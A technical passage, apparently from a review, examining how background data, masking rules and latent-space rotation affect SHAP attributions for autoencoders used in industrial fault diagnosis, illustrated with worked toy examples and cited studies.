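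If the background contains both rows, the attributions are the averages of the two results, $(2.75, 3.25)$. This holds for any number of rows, because $v(S)$ is an average over the rows and the Shapley formula is linear in $v$. The average can hide differences between rows. Here it makes the two inputs look about equally important, which isn't true of either comparison. Looking at the attributions for each row, or at least for a few groups of similar rows, would reveal the disagreement.

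*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise treats a forecasting network's differing attributions, when only the reference changes, as answers to different questions, with neither being wrong. One of its alternative references draws replacement values from real states close to the one being explained, so the attributions show how the forecast depends on small, realistic departures from the current state rather than on the difference from an average state.

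### Why people use the whole training set

The opposing view is that an encoder's training data is its natural background. In Janzing and colleagues' derivation of independent masking, the values of absent inputs keep the frequencies they have in the plant, and a large sample of ordinary operation is the obvious way to represent those frequencies. The base value is then the encoder's average output on that data. Using a single background for every sample also makes it reasonable to compare attributions between samples or average them into a ranking.

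When the background is the whole training set, rows that have little to do with the sample can still affect its attributions. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares two datasets that differ in how the output depends on the inputs within one group of points. For a point far from that group, both features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, had positive attributions with the first dataset. With the second, the attribution of $x_1$ rose and that of $x_2$ became negative. The same happened when the true formulas replaced the networks trained on the datasets, so training error was not the cause.

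*VARSHAP* describes this as a flaw in SHAP and proposes a local method instead. But the result is a problem only for someone who wants to know what matters near the sample. If someone asks why an output differs from the average over all the data, the distant group should count because it is part of that average.

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, raises a different objection, that the average may not be what the user wants to compare with. In one of his examples, a person with an average credit score wants to know why it isn't higher. With the whole dataset as the background, her attributions sum to about zero because her score barely differs from the average. The same happens with a wafer whose latent value is average when the engineer expected it to be high.

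Even for the question "why this value and not the average?", there is more than one possible background. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the background should contain only real rows whose outputs are close to the average. The whole training set has the same base value, but that value is an average over rows with very high and very low outputs.

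Hentschel's example is $f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input, $(0, 0)$, is only 1, so the output for a single row of column means is a poor substitute for the average output. Rows with outputs near 2 tend to have a higher than usual $x_2$. With 101 such rows as the background, the attributions over a million samples averaged 0.62 for $x_1$ and −0.56 for $x_2$. With the whole distribution as the background, both would average zero.

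Hentschel calls the selected rows "canonical", but the example seems to show that the question has two reasonable answers. The method is also awkward for encoders. A wafer with an average value in latent dimension 17 may have an extreme value in dimension 18, so each dimension would need its own background. Hentschel handles several outputs together by choosing rows near the average on all of them, but warns that very many outputs may require extra steps. With 64 latent dimensions, few or no rows may be near the average on every dimension.

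### What different backgrounds explain about a latent dimension

Suppose 10% of the production runs in a training set failed. A temperature sensor averages 60 degrees in the good runs and 80 in the failed ones, and latent dimension 17 rises by 0.1 for each degree. A new run reads 75 and fails. The sensor's attribution is 0.1 times the difference between 75 and the background mean:

| Background | Mean reading | Attribution | What the attribution explains about dimension 17 |
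|---|---|---|---|
| All training runs | 62 | +1.3 | Why its value differs from the overall average |
| Good runs only | 60 | +1.5 | Why its value differs from that of a normal run |
| Failed runs only | 80 | −0.5 | Why its value differs from that of other failures |
| The 100 good runs most similar to this one | 71 | +0.4 | Why its value differs from that of similar runs that went well |
| The previous run | 74 | +0.1 | What has changed since then |

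Good runs are the natural background for most fault diagnosis, because engineers usually want to know how a bad run differs from normal operation. The negative attribution with failed runs as the background is also correct, since the run is cooler than a typical failed run, but it doesn't mean that the temperature was harmless.

The engineer can also choose background rows that match the sample on something the explanation should leave out. For example, the Tennessee Eastman plant has several operating modes. If the background contains runs from every mode, the highest attributions may only show which mode the plant was in. Using only runs from the sample's own mode removes most of the effect of mode, so the attributions reflect the fault more closely.

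A single reference run is fast because each coalition needs only one encoder evaluation, but the choice of run is often hard to justify. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a case in which switching the baseline from zero to the mean reversed the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input. That case used integrated gradients, a method that follows the output's slope along a line from one reference input to the sample. A real run with a clear role, such as the last one before an alarm, avoids the problem because comparing the sample with it is meaningful in itself.

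The idea of using similar samples with a different outcome comes from *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022), which sought explanations that would help a rejected loan applicant get accepted. With the training set as background, a negative attribution means that a feature protects the applicant against rejection compared with the average person, which doesn't tell the applicant what to change. The paper's method, counterfactual SHAP, instead compares each applicant with the 100 most similar people whom the model accepted. It also reports whether the applicant's value for each feature is above or below the average of those 100.

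Albini and colleagues tested counterfactual SHAP on two credit datasets and one on wine quality, with up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. They simulated applicants who changed only the few features with the highest attributions until the decision flipped, and measured the size of the change in percentiles. They compared the 100 neighbours as background data with the whole training set, all rows with the other label, and all rows with the other prediction. On all three datasets, applicants who followed counterfactual SHAP needed a smaller change more often than a larger one.

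This is good evidence that the background should fit the purpose, but the comparison was not quite even. With counterfactual SHAP, applicants also received directions of change based on their own neighbours. With the other backgrounds, all applicants received the same directions, based on each feature's correlation with the label across the training set. Some of counterfactual SHAP's advantage may have come from the directions rather than the attributions.

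A latent dimension doesn't divide runs into accepted and rejected, so applying the method to an encoder requires a label or a downstream classifier to identify the good runs. The attributions would still explain why a run's latent value differs from those of similar good runs, not the classifier's decision.

### The first rows of the training set

CLAIRE's algorithm treats the first $k$ training rows as a representative background, which is reasonable if the rows have been shuffled. Ghahramani and Zhou used stratified sampling, and functions that do this usually shuffle the rows, so their first $k$ may well have been a random sample. But the algorithm doesn't include a shuffling step, and someone who copies it may have an unshuffled file.

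If the rows are in time order, a background made of the first rows comes from the earliest production, perhaps before a sensor drifted or a machine was replaced. The attributions for every later sample would then partly reflect that change. If the file lists all the good runs first, the background contains only good runs, and samples are compared with normal operation instead of the intended average. In simulated data, the first 100 rows could all be consecutive moments of a single run.

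Shuffling doesn't guarantee the right mixture either when $k$ is small. With a failure rate of 10%, ten random rows have a 35% chance of containing no failures. A hundred random rows will usually contain between 4 and 16 failures. Sampling each class separately fixes the proportions, but the first few rows of a stratified training set can still have the wrong mixture.

Oversampling is harder to notice. Ghahramani and Zhou list it among their methods for dealing with the shortage of faulty samples, but don't say whether they took the background rows from the data before or after oversampling. If oversampling raises the share of failed runs from 10% to 50%, the average temperature in the example rises from 62 to 70 and the attribution falls from 1.3 to 0.5. But if the software adds the extra failures at the end of the table, a background taken from the first rows doesn't include them, and the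 attribution stays near 1.3. Outlier removal, which Ghahramani and Zhou also list, can exclude unusual but real operating conditions from the background.

*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) argues for balancing the classes, using hospital records and Deep SHAP. It also notes that the samples chosen for explanation affect the overall ranking of features, which matters for CLAIRE because its ranking averages over the first rows of the test set. Balancing ensures that the rare class has some influence, but the base value then corresponds to a hypothetical plant in which half the runs fail. It is useful for comparing the two classes, but the background should keep the real proportions if the aim is to compare a run with the plant's average.

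Readers therefore need to know how many rows the masker actually used, how many came from each class and operating mode, and how the analyst picked them, including the random seed and whether the rows were picked before or after oversampling and outlier removal. Comparing each latent dimension's base value with its average over all the training rows is a useful check. A large gap means that the background differs from the training set, but a small one doesn't prove that they match, since the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ had the same base value.

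SHAP's default limit of 100 background rows can also change the proportions of a stratified set of 1,000. The `max_samples` argument of SHAP's independent masker raises the limit. SHAP now logs a message when it drops rows, but only at the INFO level, which Python doesn't display by default.

### How many rows are enough

Two backgrounds can give different attributions because they represent different populations or because they are different random samples from the same one. Using more rows reduces only the difference due to sampling. In the temperature example, suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees across all training runs. The mean of 100 random rows then has a standard error of 1 degree, which gives the attribution of 1.3 a standard error of 0.1. With 1,000 rows, the attribution's standard error falls to about 0.03. A background of failed runs would still give −0.5,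 however many rows it had.

SHAP's documentation for Deep SHAP says that the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ background rows, and describes 100 rows as good and 1,000 as very good. It calls this error a variance, but the standard error shrinks at this rate. The advice is about estimating the expected output, which is the base value. If a latent dimension has a standard deviation of 1, 100 rows estimate its average to within about 0.1.

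Each attribution is also an average over the background rows, so its error shrinks at the same rate. A ranking is different because it depends on the gaps between attributions. Let $g$ be the true gap between two features' attributions, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of that gap from one background row to another. The chance that $N$ random rows put the two features in the wrong order is roughly

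$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g\sqrt{N}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If $g$ is 0.01 and $s$ is 0.2, the order is wrong about 31% of the time with 100 rows and 6% with 1,000. If $g$ is only 0.001, it is still wrong 44% of the time with 1,000 rows. No fixed number of rows is enough for every ranking, and a long list of sensors is likely to have many small gaps.

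*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that, in hospital records, both the SHAP values and the ranking of variables changed with the random choice of background rows. They changed less as the background grew from 100 rows to 1,000. The most and least important variables had more stable ranks than those in the middle. One plausible reason is that variables in the middle have similar importance, so small errors can change their order.

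Hwang and colleagues measured how much the rankings for individual people change at 100 rows, the size that SHAP's own tutorials often use. They took four datasets on income, credit and diabetes, trained several kinds of model, and explained each person in the test set five times with different random backgrounds. These are the results with Kernel SHAP for a neural network on three of the datasets:

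| Dataset | Features | People explained | Two runs disagree on the top feature | Five runs don't all agree on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The attributions changed very little between runs. By a standard distance measure, almost no pair of runs differed by more than Hwang and colleagues' threshold. The rankings still changed because many features had similar attributions, but they were more stable with more background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs had different features in their top three in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and 19% with 1,600.

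The attributions for one German Credit applicant varied widely over the five runs, even though the model predicted bad credit risk with 94% probability. The attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from 2nd to 11th. This applicant was an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs, while this applicant had none.

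Hwang and colleagues warn that they couldn't fully control the random choice of coalitions, so the background may not account for all the disagreement between runs. With ten or fewer features, their Kernel SHAP runs covered every coalition, which leaves the background as the likely cause. On Diabetes, the disagreement fell to about zero when all 313 training rows served as background. German Credit has too many coalitions to cover, and explanations of neural networks still differed in their top three features in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons with all 790 rows. Those runs all had the same background, so the remaining disagreement must have come from sampling coalitions.

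Hwang and colleagues' test on heart-rhythm data, which had 278 features, is closer to the case of an encoder with hundreds of sensors. Two runs disagreed on the top feature in 34% to 38% of comparisons, and on the top three in about 80%. The software sampled only 1,024 coalitions and kept ten features per explanation, so the estimator could have caused much of the disagreement. Explanations were steadier when Hentschel kept the coalitions fixed and redrew only the 100 background rows for a digit classifier with 64 input pixels. Two runs shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels, and the attributions changed by about 10% of their typical size.

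The same test is easy to run on an encoder by redrawing the background several times with the feature orders fixed, then redrawing the orders with the background fixed. More background rows will help if most of the variation in the attributions comes from redrawing the background, and more permutation cycles will help if most of it comes from redrawing the orders. For an encoder of CLAIRE's size, going from 100 to 1,000 rows raises the time for one cycle from about one second to about ten seconds per sample, which is often acceptable.

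Many studies report only one background per model. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, used 40 random training rows to run Deep SHAP on networks that detect depression from brain recordings. Deep SHAP's channel rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.44 with those of four other methods, where 1 means identical order. Three of those four methods correlated with one another at 0.87 or more. Šarčević and Frid attribute Deep SHAP's lower agreement mostly to differences between the methods, which may be right. But each of their five rounds used a new network as well as new rows, so they couldn't tell how much the choice of 40 rows contributed.

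A ranking averaged over many samples, like CLAIRE's, should be steadier than the ranking for one sample. Suppose the temperature readings are normally distributed with mean 62 and standard deviation 10, but the background mean is 63. The attribution for the run at 75 falls by 8%, from 1.3 to 1.2. But the mean absolute attribution over all runs rises by only about 0.5%, because the one-degree error makes some attributions larger and others smaller. A background from a different population can still change the average a lot. With only failed runs in the background, the sensor's mean absolute attribution more than doubles, from 0.80 to 1.83.

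### Stable but different

Many users summarise the training data with k-means instead of drawing random rows. K-means groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. The attributions then hardly change from run to run, which makes them look more reliable. Hwang and colleagues checked this on two datasets by comparing the k-means attributions with those based on the full training set.

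For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, a background of 100 k-means cluster centres gave different top three features from the full training set in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for 100 random rows. The software evaluated every coalition, so the difference came from the background. K-means reduced the variation between runs, but if the goal was to approximate the full training set, the runs repeated nearly the same wrong answer. Hwang and colleagues describe a compressed background more neutrally, as defining a different target.

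Averaging rows removes their spread, which can change the average output of a nonlinear encoder. Suppose a latent dimension is $x^2$ and a cluster has three rows, with $x$ equal to −1, 0 and 1. The average of $x^2$ over the three rows is ⅔, but $x^2$ at the cluster's centre is 0. A centre can also combine readings that never occurred together.

Putting a cluster summary into a masker, as CLAIRE's procedure would, causes another problem. In Hwang and colleagues' setup, Kernel SHAP weighted each centre by the size of its cluster, but the masker for the permutation estimator weighted every centre equally. With equal weights, a cluster of five unusual runs has as much influence as a cluster of 5,000 ordinary ones. Random rows avoid both problems but add some visible noise.

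Getting the same result every time therefore isn't evidence of a good background. CLAIRE's first $k$ rows would give the same background on every run even if they were unrepresentative. Hentschel's selected rows don't change between runs either, but Hentschel acknowledges that uncertainty remains from collecting different training data or refitting the model.

### Can the analyst pick the story?

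If every background gives a valid answer to some question, an analyst could choose whichever gives the most convenient result. This objection is serious because it is easy to hide a sensor. Suppose thermometer A reads 90 in the sample and the analyst uses only background rows where it also reads 90. Adding A to a coalition then changes nothing, so its attribution is exactly zero, even if the encoder relies heavily on A.

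Watson replies that rejecting the idea of a single correct explanation doesn't mean accepting every explanation as equally good. How good an explanation is depends on who wants it and why. A plant manager who asks why a run differs from normal operation has, in effect, specified a background of normal runs. If normal runs are usually near 60 degrees, a background whose rows are all at 90 doesn't answer the manager's question, and anyone who can see the rows can point this out.

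Requiring everyone to use the training set would leave the analyst fewer choices, but they would still decide which months of production to train on, whether to oversample failures and which outliers to drop. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sensibly suggests that a result that depends on the baseline is a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to neural networks for physical simulations, also recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution. In that paper, changing the baseline produced very different attribution maps but hardly affected their score on a faithfulness test, so analysts can't rely on such a score to choose the background.

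Disclosing the background rows helps only if someone can check them. A process engineer can probably judge whether the selected runs are normal, but a rejected loan applicant can't inspect a table of other customers. When the analyst has an interest in the result, the recipient of the explanation or a regulator should specify the background before anyone computes the attributions. This fits Merrick and Taly's view that the person asking should choose the background.

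Under independent masking, a sensor's attribution can't exceed the largest change the sensor can cause, whatever the background. An analyst who picks the background selectively can therefore hide a sensor that matters but can't make one with no effect appear to matter. A large attribution, if computed accurately, shows that the encoder uses the sensor. Showing that the encoder doesn't use a sensor takes more than a small attribution against one background. The analyst should vary the sensor's reading over its whole range while keeping the other inputs fixed, and repeat this for many different runs.

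## Whether inputs that never occur spoil the result

Varying one sensor's reading while holding the others fixed soon produces inputs that the plant never would. Independent masking does this on a much larger scale. Its critics think these inputs ruin the attributions, while its supporters accept them as necessary for finding out what the encoder computes. The two sides disagree directly on this point, whereas on most others they are answering different questions.

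*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice of masking rule a catch-22, because conditional masking needs an extra model of the inputs and independent masking runs the explained model on inputs unlike any in its training data. The paper gives the example of a table with two independent columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a third column that is their product. If masking keeps $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ but takes the third value from another row, the model may get a row whose third value is −0.5 instead of 6. The model learned very little about such rows in training, but its outputs on them are still used to compute the attributions.

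Encoders are a hard case because their inputs are so redundant that almost any mixture of two rows breaks some relationship between features. The reconstruction loss also measures errors only on training rows, so the encoder's output on any other input is a by-product of the random starting weights, the network's shape and when training stopped. We can at least judge whether a predicted price for an odd house is sensible, but we have no way to judge the value of a latent dimension for a wafer that could not exist.

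### Two encoders that agree on every real input

Suppose two binary inputs always agree, so that the data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, equally often. Encoder A computes $z = x_1$. Encoder B computes $z = x_1 + 10x_1(1-x_2)$. B's extra term is zero at both points in the data, so the two encoders have the same reconstruction loss, which is zero if the decoder copies $z$ into both positions. They differ only at $(1,0)$, where A outputs 1 and B outputs 11.

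For the sample $(1,1)$, the values of the coalitions are:

| Known features | A, independent masking | B, independent masking | A or B, conditional masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | (11 + 1)/2 = 6 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attributions** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(3, −2.5)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

Encoder B's latent value is only 0.5 above average, but independent masking attributes 3 to $x_1$ and $-2.5$ to $x_2$. These attributions correctly describe B as a program, since switching $x_2$ from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ is 1 does lower the output by 10, but no real input triggers this behaviour. With a constant $c$ in place of the 10, the attributions are $0.5 + c/4$ and $-c/4$, so their size grows without limit as $c$ increases, while the latent values on real data stay at 0 and 1.

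For any encoder $f$ of these two inputs, independent masking at $(1,1)$ gives

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,1) - f(0,0)\bigr], \qquad \phi_1 - \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,1)\bigr].$$

The two real inputs determine the total, but its division among the features depends only on the two inputs that never occur. This is the strongest one-line algebraic argument I know against independent masking, and it applies to encoder A as much as to B.

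Conditional masking has the opposite weakness. It gives both encoders the same attributions, so an engineer can't tell from them that B's latent value would jump to 11 if the second sensor stuck at 0.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. They prove that SHAP is not informative if we know only that the model is a decision tree, but is informative if we also know that the tree is shallow. For an encoder, a limit on how fast its output can change would give a comparable assurance. A tight enough limit would rule out an output of 11 next to outputs of 0 and 1.

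### Broken sensors and half-mixed rows

Broken sensors are the best justification for running an encoder on unrealistic inputs, but they justify few of the coalitions SHAP evaluates. A stuck thermometer gives the encoder one wrong reading, while a coalition of 250 out of 500 sensors gives it a row with half its readings from another day. Coalition sizes in a permutation cycle are spread evenly from 0 to 500, so only about 2% of the coalitions replace ten readings or fewer. Someone who cares about single faults would do better to replace one reading at a time and record the change in the latent value.

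Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that masking changes a model's output because it replaces the inputs. They object that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the random seed and on settings that the designer never meant to influence the explanation. Two training runs that are equally good on real data could therefore rank the sensors differently because of the seed or those settings. A dishonest developer can also exploit this to make a model's explanations deliberately misleading.

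People who read explanations don't necessarily notice the problem. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts rated several Shapley variants and found the clearest to be one that draws each absent column separately. That variant breaks even more relationships between columns than drawing whole background rows does.

### Keeping only the realistic masked inputs

One compromise is to mask independently and then throw away the unrealistic results. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* defines the value of a coalition as

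$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}}) \mid (x_S, Z_{\text{rest}}) \in R\bigr],$$

where $R$ is a region that contains the realistic inputs, such as the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the data. In practice, a second model judges whether each masked input lies in $R$, and $v(S)$ is the average output over those that do. If two encoders differ by at most $\delta$ inside $R$, their values for any coalition also differ by at most $\delta$, whatever they do outside it.

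The paper tests this on two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs $x_1$. Independent masking correctly ranked $x_1$ first for all 500 samples. The restricted method ranked $x_2$ first for 4% of samples, and conditional masking for more than 30%. A second model gave the same output inside the region but added $5x_2$ outside it. For this model, independent masking ranked $x_2$ first for more than half the samples, compared with about 10% for the restricted method.

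This is a good result, but it comes from two inputs that allow many realistic mixtures, and redundant data allow far fewer. In the two-encoder example, the region contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Once $x_1$ is fixed at 1, $x_2$ can only be 1, so the restricted method gives $(0.25, 0.25)$ for both encoders, as conditional masking does. According to the paper, its values reflect the model's causal use of the inputs less well when the region is sparse or has few dimensions compared with the input space. The data people give to autoencoders occupy this kind of region.

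Discarding unrealistic masked inputs may also leave none to average. Suppose a plant has 20 pairs of redundant sensors, the pairs vary independently of one another, and a sensor's reading from a random background row is compatible with its partner's original reading a quarter of the time. A coalition of half the sensors keeps one reading and replaces the other in about ten pairs, so roughly one masked input in a million is realistic. A background of 100 or 1,000 rows would usually produce no realistic inputs for that coalition.

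### Using rules that the data must obey

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) replaces the estimated region with exact rules. Many tables come from databases in which some columns determine others. For example, an applicant's age determines whether the "life stage" column is young, middle or older. RelShap collects such rules from the database's design, the query that produced the table and the data, and allows only masked inputs that obey them. If a coalition contains an age of 35, the life stage must be "middle", whichever background row supplies the other values.

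To test the method, Lee and colleagues wrote a model that outputs 1 for anyone over 50 and adds an extra amount only when age and life stage contradict each other. No real applicant triggers the extra term, so age should rank first. They then measured how many coalitions led to a contradiction:

| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Independent masking, with Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
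| Manifold-restricted | 5.1% |
| Conditional masking | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

Only RelShap ranked age first however large the extra term was. As the term grew, Kernel SHAP attributed more to life stage. Perfect conditional masking would never have broken the rule either, so the 4.8% of cases in which conditional masking did break it come from errors in estimating the conditional distribution. The test slightly favours RelShap, because the only thing that can go wrong is a violation of a rule that RelShap is given.

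On nine other datasets, standard estimators produced inputs that broke at least one rule in 64% to 93% of coalitions on average, depending on the estimator and on which rules were counted. Enforcing the rules usually changed the feature rankings by more than expected from a random-ranking benchmark. These results show that the problem is common, but not that the new rankings are better, because the real datasets have no known correct ranking.

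This approach suits sensor tables poorly. Two thermometers on one pipe agree only to within a degree or so, so no exact rule links them. If the file records readings to many decimal places, each value may occur only once, and an automatic search would then find that every sensor determines every other. Any single known reading would fix the whole row, so every coalition except the empty one would have the value $f(x)$, and all the sensors would get equal attributions. Lee and colleagues warn about false rules from small datasets and expect users to inspect the list of rules. In a factory, the method seems better suited to columns such as recipe, product code and operating mode, which do fix or limit other settings.

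### When a near-zero average permits dropping an input

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value can lead people to discard the lowest-ranked sensors, which is unsafe under independent masking even if a sensor's average is exactly zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They constructed a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on its first input, although that input's attribution is zero at every point of the ring.

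A version with four data points is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the real inputs are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, equally often, and the encoder computes $z = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$. On all four, $z$ equals $x_1$. For the sample $(1,0)$, with the four real inputs as background:

- With neither input known, the average output is 0.
- With only $x_1$ known, the outputs are 1, 1, −3 and −3, which average −1.
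- With only $x_2$ known, the outputs are 1, −1, 0 and 0, which average 0.
- With both known, the output is 1.

Adding $x_1$ lowers the value by 1 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0. The attribution of $x_2$ is 1. For $(-1,0)$ the attributions are 0 and −1, and for the other two samples they are all 0. The mean absolute values are therefore 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, which is the reverse of the ranking someone would need to decide which feature to drop. Fixing $x_2$ at 0 would leave the latent value of every real sample unchanged, but without $x_1$ we couldn't tell a latent value of 1 from one of −1.

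Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose looking at more unrealistic inputs. They prove that an encoder can do without an input if that input's attribution is zero on every combination of values that the inputs take separately. The example has nine such combinations, and at $(1,1)$ the attribution of $x_1$ is −2, which shows that the encoder depends on $x_1$. In practice, they recommend shuffling each column of the data separately and using the shuffled table both as the background and as the samples to explain. With enough rows, both inputs in the example then score 0.5. This prevents the mistake of dropping $x_1$, but it also means keeping $x_2$, which the encoder doesn't need on the real data.

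For averages that are small but not zero, they prove a bound. If the output lies between 0 and 1 and the shuffled average for an input is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that ignores the input satisfies

$$E\bigl[(f(X^*) - g(X^*))^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon,$$

where $X^*$ is a shuffled row and $d$ is the number of inputs. A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even when Kernel SHAP estimates the true Shapley values badly. But with 500 sensors, $d^2$ is 250,000. The squared difference can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound says nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.000004.

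The bound also concerns the average over shuffled rows, and real rows can be a tiny fraction of those. If the inputs include 20 pairs of binary duplicates, each equally often 0 or 1, every pair agrees in all real rows but in only about one shuffled row in a million. An encoder could depend on a sensor in every real row and in no others, and the sensor's average over shuffled rows would still be close to zero.

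Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for choosing which features to drop. For an encoder, a direct test is to replace a sensor's reading with a prediction from the other sensors and measure how much the latent values change, using real rows that were not used to fit the predictor.

### What denoising training might change

Ghahramani and Zhou used denoising training, so CLAIRE's encoder was trained on some corrupted inputs. According to the review *Representation Learning* (2012), such training teaches a network to turn a corrupted row into a nearby row that is more typical of the data.

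In the two-encoder example, training with the right kind of corruption would determine the encoder's outputs on the inputs that never occur. Suppose training sometimes flips one of the two inputs. The encoder then gets $(1,0)$, which is equally likely to be a corrupted $(1,1)$ or a corrupted $(0,0)$, so the reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error is ½ for both inputs. If the decoder copies $z$, the best latent value is also ½ for $(1,0)$, and likewise for $(0,1)$. The division of the total depends on the encoder's outputs at these two points. Since they are now equal, independent masking gives $(0.25, 0.25)$, the same as conditional masking.

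In real training, a flexible decoder could learn to turn a latent value of 11 into a reconstruction of ½, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a sensible latent value. CLAIRE's penalty on latent variance should help, because it applies to the latent values of the corrupted rows and rises when they are extreme.

The type of corruption matters more, and Ghahramani and Zhou don't specify theirs. *SubTab* (2021), a method for learning from tables, uses three common types. Gaussian noise shifts readings slightly, so it would rarely pair a 90 with a 60. Zeroing pairs the 90 with a 0, a different unrealistic input (unless the data are standardised, which makes 0 the column's mean). Swap noise replaces a reading with another from the same column, which comes closest to independent masking. Even then, the amount of mixing may differ. If the noise replaces about 20% of the readings, roughly 60%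 of the coalitions in a permutation cycle mix the sample and the background more thoroughly than training did.

Hase and colleagues tried a stronger version of the idea on text classifiers. For each training example, they added a copy with at least half of its words randomly removed. Accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average. This suggests that training on masked inputs can make a model's behaviour on them much less arbitrary, though a latent dimension has no correct label to train on, as a classifier does.

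To test whether denoising helps an encoder, one could train several autoencoders with it and several without, changing only the random seed within each group. Each autoencoder would then process the same unseen real rows and the same inputs masked by SHAP, with the masked inputs sorted by the share of readings replaced. The comparison should use the reconstructions, because latent dimensions change order between runs while each reconstructed reading belongs to the same sensor in every run. If denoising helps, the ratio of disagreement on masked inputs to disagreement on real rows should be lower among the autoencoders trained with it.

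An easier check uses only the existing encoder and counts how many masked inputs produce a latent value outside the range found on real rows. Encoder B would fail because of its value of 11. Encoder A would pass, even though its training data did not determine how it divides the credit between its two inputs.

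## Whether a single latent dimension is a sound thing to explain

Even if the background rows and the masking rule are well chosen, a SHAP value of 0.25 for one sensor on latent dimension 17 describes only one coordinate of the encoder's output. The autoencoder could have stored the same information in many other sets of coordinates, and the sensor's attributions would have been different in each.

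### A rotation that reverses the ranking

Multiply the latent vector by a rotation matrix $Q$ and let the decoder undo it, which leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Each new latent dimension is a weighted sum of the old ones:

$$z'_m = \sum_{l} Q_{ml}\, z_l$$

Under either masking rule, $v(S)$ is an average of outputs, so a coalition's value for the new dimension is the same weighted sum of its values for the old dimensions. The Shapley formula only multiplies these values by fixed weights and adds them up. It follows that

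$$\phi_i'^{(m)} = \sum_{l} Q_{ml}\, \phi_i^{(l)}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Phi_i' = Q\,\Phi_i,$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the vector of feature $i$'s attributions on all the latent dimensions. The attributions rotate with the latent vector. The derivation works for any matrix, so it also covers stretching a dimension.

A small linear encoder shows what this does to a ranking. Let $z_1 = x_A + 0.6x_B$ and $z_2 = 0.6x_B$, let both features average 0 in the background, and let both equal 1 in the sample. Feature A then has attributions of 1 and 0 on the two dimensions, and feature B has 0.6 and 0.6. Averaging absolute values over dimensions, as CLAIRE's ranking does, gives A 0.5 and B 0.6, so B ranks first. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees gives an equally good encoder with $z_1' = 0.71x_A$ and $z_2' = 0.71x_A + 0.85x_B$, and now A ranks first:

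| Latent space | Attributions of A | Attributions of B | Mean absolute value, A and B | Length, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.50 and 0.60 | 1 and 0.85 |
| Rotated by 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.85) | 0.71 and 0.42 | 1 and 0.85 |
| Second dimension halved | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.50 and 0.45 | 1 and 0.67 |
| Second dimension doubled | (1, 0) | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.50 and 0.90 | 1 and 1.34 |

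The last column gives the Euclidean length of each attribution vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Rotation doesn't change this length, so ranking features by it puts A first in the top two rows.

A rotation can change a feature's score more when there are more dimensions. For a single sample and $k$ dimensions, a feature's mean absolute attribution can lie anywhere between the length of its attribution vector divided by $k$ and that length divided by $\sqrt{k}$. With 64 dimensions, these limits differ by a factor of 8. In Ghahramani and Zhou's semiconductor ranking, the first feature scores only 1.6 times as much as the tenth (0.0380 against 0.0241), so a rotation could easily reorder the features.

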